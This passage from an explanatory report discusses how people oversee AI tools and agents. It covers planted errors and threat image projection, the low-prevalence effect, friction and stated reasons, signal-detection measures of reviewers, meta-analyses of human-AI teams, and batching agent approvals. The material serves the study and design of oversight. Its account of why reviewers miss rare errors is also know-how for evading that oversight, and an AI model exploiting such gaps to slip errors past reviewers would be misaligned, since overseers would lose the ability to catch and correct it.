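The main drawback of this method is the time it takes. A radiologist who must read every scan unaided saves no time with the tool, and she may start entering hasty first answers just to unlock it. A lawyer can't form a first opinion on a contract too long for her to read. But where the method is practical, it gives the hospital a record of first answers, which it needs to measure whether its staff rely on the tool appropriately.

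### Planting errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. The effect makes oversight harder as systems improve, because their errors become rarer.

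Many airports use threat image projection to make threats seem less rare. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and once the screener detects the threat, it tells her that the threat was fictitious. It also records the share of these threats she detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report an average detection rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

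That 88% may overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners detected every unrealistic image, they would have detected only about 82% of the realistic ones. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would score 100%.

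Real threats are so rare that airports can't easily measure whether the planted ones help screeners find them. Becker and colleagues therefore tested the idea on students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, they added 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, to 150 ordinary trials. The students' detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

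Eye tracking showed that the students looked earlier at letters resembling the target the researchers had planted most often, but didn't inspect more letters. In another experiment, detection didn't improve for a target the researchers never planted. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore make its pharmacists better at noticing wrong doses but no better at noticing missing warnings. It would have to vary the errors, and that still wouldn't prepare staff for a kind of error nobody had imagined.

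Results from students searching for letters may not hold for pharmacists reading replies. Planting errors also adds work, and the software must withdraw each one before it reaches a patient. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used the same method to measure attention, but one planted command per session was unlikely to sustain it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They concede that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. If managers did, staff would have a reason to learn what planted errors look like instead of looking for real ones.

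### Friction, reasons and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues also propose adding deliberate friction to the supervision of AI agents. An agent might stop before a consequential step until the user has verified something, or ask the user, "what evidence would change your mind?" For example, a hospital clerk could have to enter the number of patients affected before her agent cancels a clinic. If the software also required this before every harmless step, she would soon type numbers without thinking.

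The evidence for friction is mixed. The 30-second wait before the AI's suggestion helped people in Buçinca's experiment, perhaps because they used it to form their own view. But Becker and colleagues cite a study in which making people wait before they could respond did not remove the low-prevalence effect. Showing searchers which parts of a display they hadn't looked at didn't help either. A delay probably does little unless the person has something useful to do during it.

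Requiring an overseer to give reasons for her approval would make her do something, but she could simply write "looks fine." Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. A pharmacist might write that she approved a reply but would have rejected it if the patient took a blood thinner. A colleague can check that against the patient's record, so a made-up reason can be caught even if it sounds convincing.

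Lumbroso supports the proposal with examples from his own software projects, which he describes as illustrations rather than controlled evidence. Writing reasons takes time, and staff may copy old ones or let a language model write them. If the pharmacist has to justify only her objections, she also has an incentive to approve. Sterz and colleagues warned of the same incentive when overrides must be reported. A hospital could avoid it by also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals.

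Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it along with compulsory breaks and shared shifts. These measures don't rely on overseers to notice when they are tired, but they require more trained people, and somebody who takes over halfway through an agent's work may not know what it has already done. Mitchell and colleagues drew their recommendations from research on automation and human attention, but didn't test them on people who supervise agents.

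### Measuring what an overseer adds

An overseer who often objects may look vigilant, but she could be objecting at random. Signal detection theory separates her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she objects. If she rejects a share *H* of the wrong outputs and a share *F* of the right ones, the two measures are:

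- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.85) is 1.04.

Suppose a hospital tests three invented reviewers on 200 outputs and plants errors in half of them.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 100 | 85 | 50 | 50 |
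| Right outputs rejected, out of 100 | 15 | 50 | 2 |
| Total rejected | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 2.07 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |

Anna and Ben reject equally often, but Ben's rejections are no more accurate than chance. Clara can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones about as well as Anna, but she catches no more errors than Ben because she objects only when she is nearly certain. Ben needs training, better information or a different job, while Clara may only need to know that her manager will support her when she objects.

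Clara's caution may suit her ordinary work. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewers behave as they did in the test, Anna will catch 17 errors but reject 147 correct outputs, while Clara will catch 10 errors and reject about 20 correct outputs. Both would probably catch fewer errors than this, because errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the test. Whether Anna is the better reviewer depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work it takes to recheck a correct output.

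According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a reviewer who works with a warning system does best with two criteria, one for cases where the system raises an alarm and another for cases where it doesn't. Needing less evidence after an alarm is therefore not automation bias in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accepting advice more readily improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

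*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that the way a tool presents its output can also change how much evidence people require without changing their accuracy. A hospital that tracked only accuracy after a redesign could miss that change.

### When two do worse than one

A reviewer with some sensitivity to the tool's errors can still make results worse by overruling it too often. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

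The results depended on the task. Pairs lost ground when they chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though the gain by itself could be due to chance. It also mattered who was better to begin with. Pairs outperformed both members when the person was the stronger one (*g* = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design:

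| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review adds least when the AI is much better at the task than the reviewer, which is also when the reviewer would most need help.

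A new analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, also finds the overall loss, in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Recchia and colleagues point out that the loss disappears from the earlier analysis when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included, which had suggested that it might be a feature of older systems.

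The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses agree, so more capable AI is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

We can't tell from these averages alone whether an overseer is worth having. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than the person or the system could alone. The analyses test only the last. A radiologist who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the few errors that would kill a patient.

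### Every case, some cases or the whole system

Having a person review every case makes most sense when she is better than the tool or has information the tool lacks, like the caseworker who reads a letter from a man in hospital. If she is better only on certain cases, and the organisation can identify them, she should concentrate on those. If the tool is better almost everywhere and she can't recognise its errors, her time is probably better spent measuring its results over many cases, within the institutional checks that Green and Laux propose.

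Some evidence supports dividing a task between the person and the AI. Pairs that did this performed better in the 2026 analysis, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, since studies that divided the work may differ in other ways. Their earlier analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear benefit.

The choice between reviewing everything and reviewing a selection also depends on time. Suppose a radiologist has five hours to check 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. If she checks them all, she has 18 seconds for each and might catch four errors. If she checks only 60 that the software flags as doubtful, she has five minutes for each and might catch three-quarters of the errors among them. The selection is better if it contains at least six of the 20 errors. If it contains 12, she would catch nine, but nobody would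 check the other eight. As with routing, or a warning light like the one in Qazi and colleagues' trial, she would also have to check a random sample of the rest.

### Automating the routine

Automating routine review makes the most sense for agents, because their users approve long streams of harmless requests and, as Anthropic's test suggested, miss most of the dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without approval, and letting software check anything that needs no judgement. The agent can also finish a unit of work and present the changes together. The hospital clerk would then see all 40 moved appointments in one list, where a cancelled clinic would be easier to notice than in the thirty-first separate request. She would still have to approve any irreversible step before the agent took it.

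Bainbridge's objection about lost practice applies here, because people would handle only the rare and difficult cases. The fall in unaided detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres may be an example of this problem.

Mitchell and colleagues share Bainbridge's concern and want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. For a radiologist, that could mean reading some scans with the tool switched off, but those patients would lose whatever benefit the tool offers. A hospital could avoid this by having her read a random tenth of scans before she sees the tool's answer. These readings would give her practice and let the hospital measure how well she does alone, although she may search less carefully if she knows the tool will also read the scan.

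It is uncertain how much skill such practice preserves. About two weeks after Yan's experiment, the trainee teachers answered new questions without AI. Those who had judged before seeing the AI's recommendations scored 47.2%, and those who had seen the recommendations first scored 40.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Working through a dozen scenarios is also very different from using a tool for years. A hospital that automates its routine cases would have to keep testing its radiologists without the tool, and increase their unaided work if their results declined.
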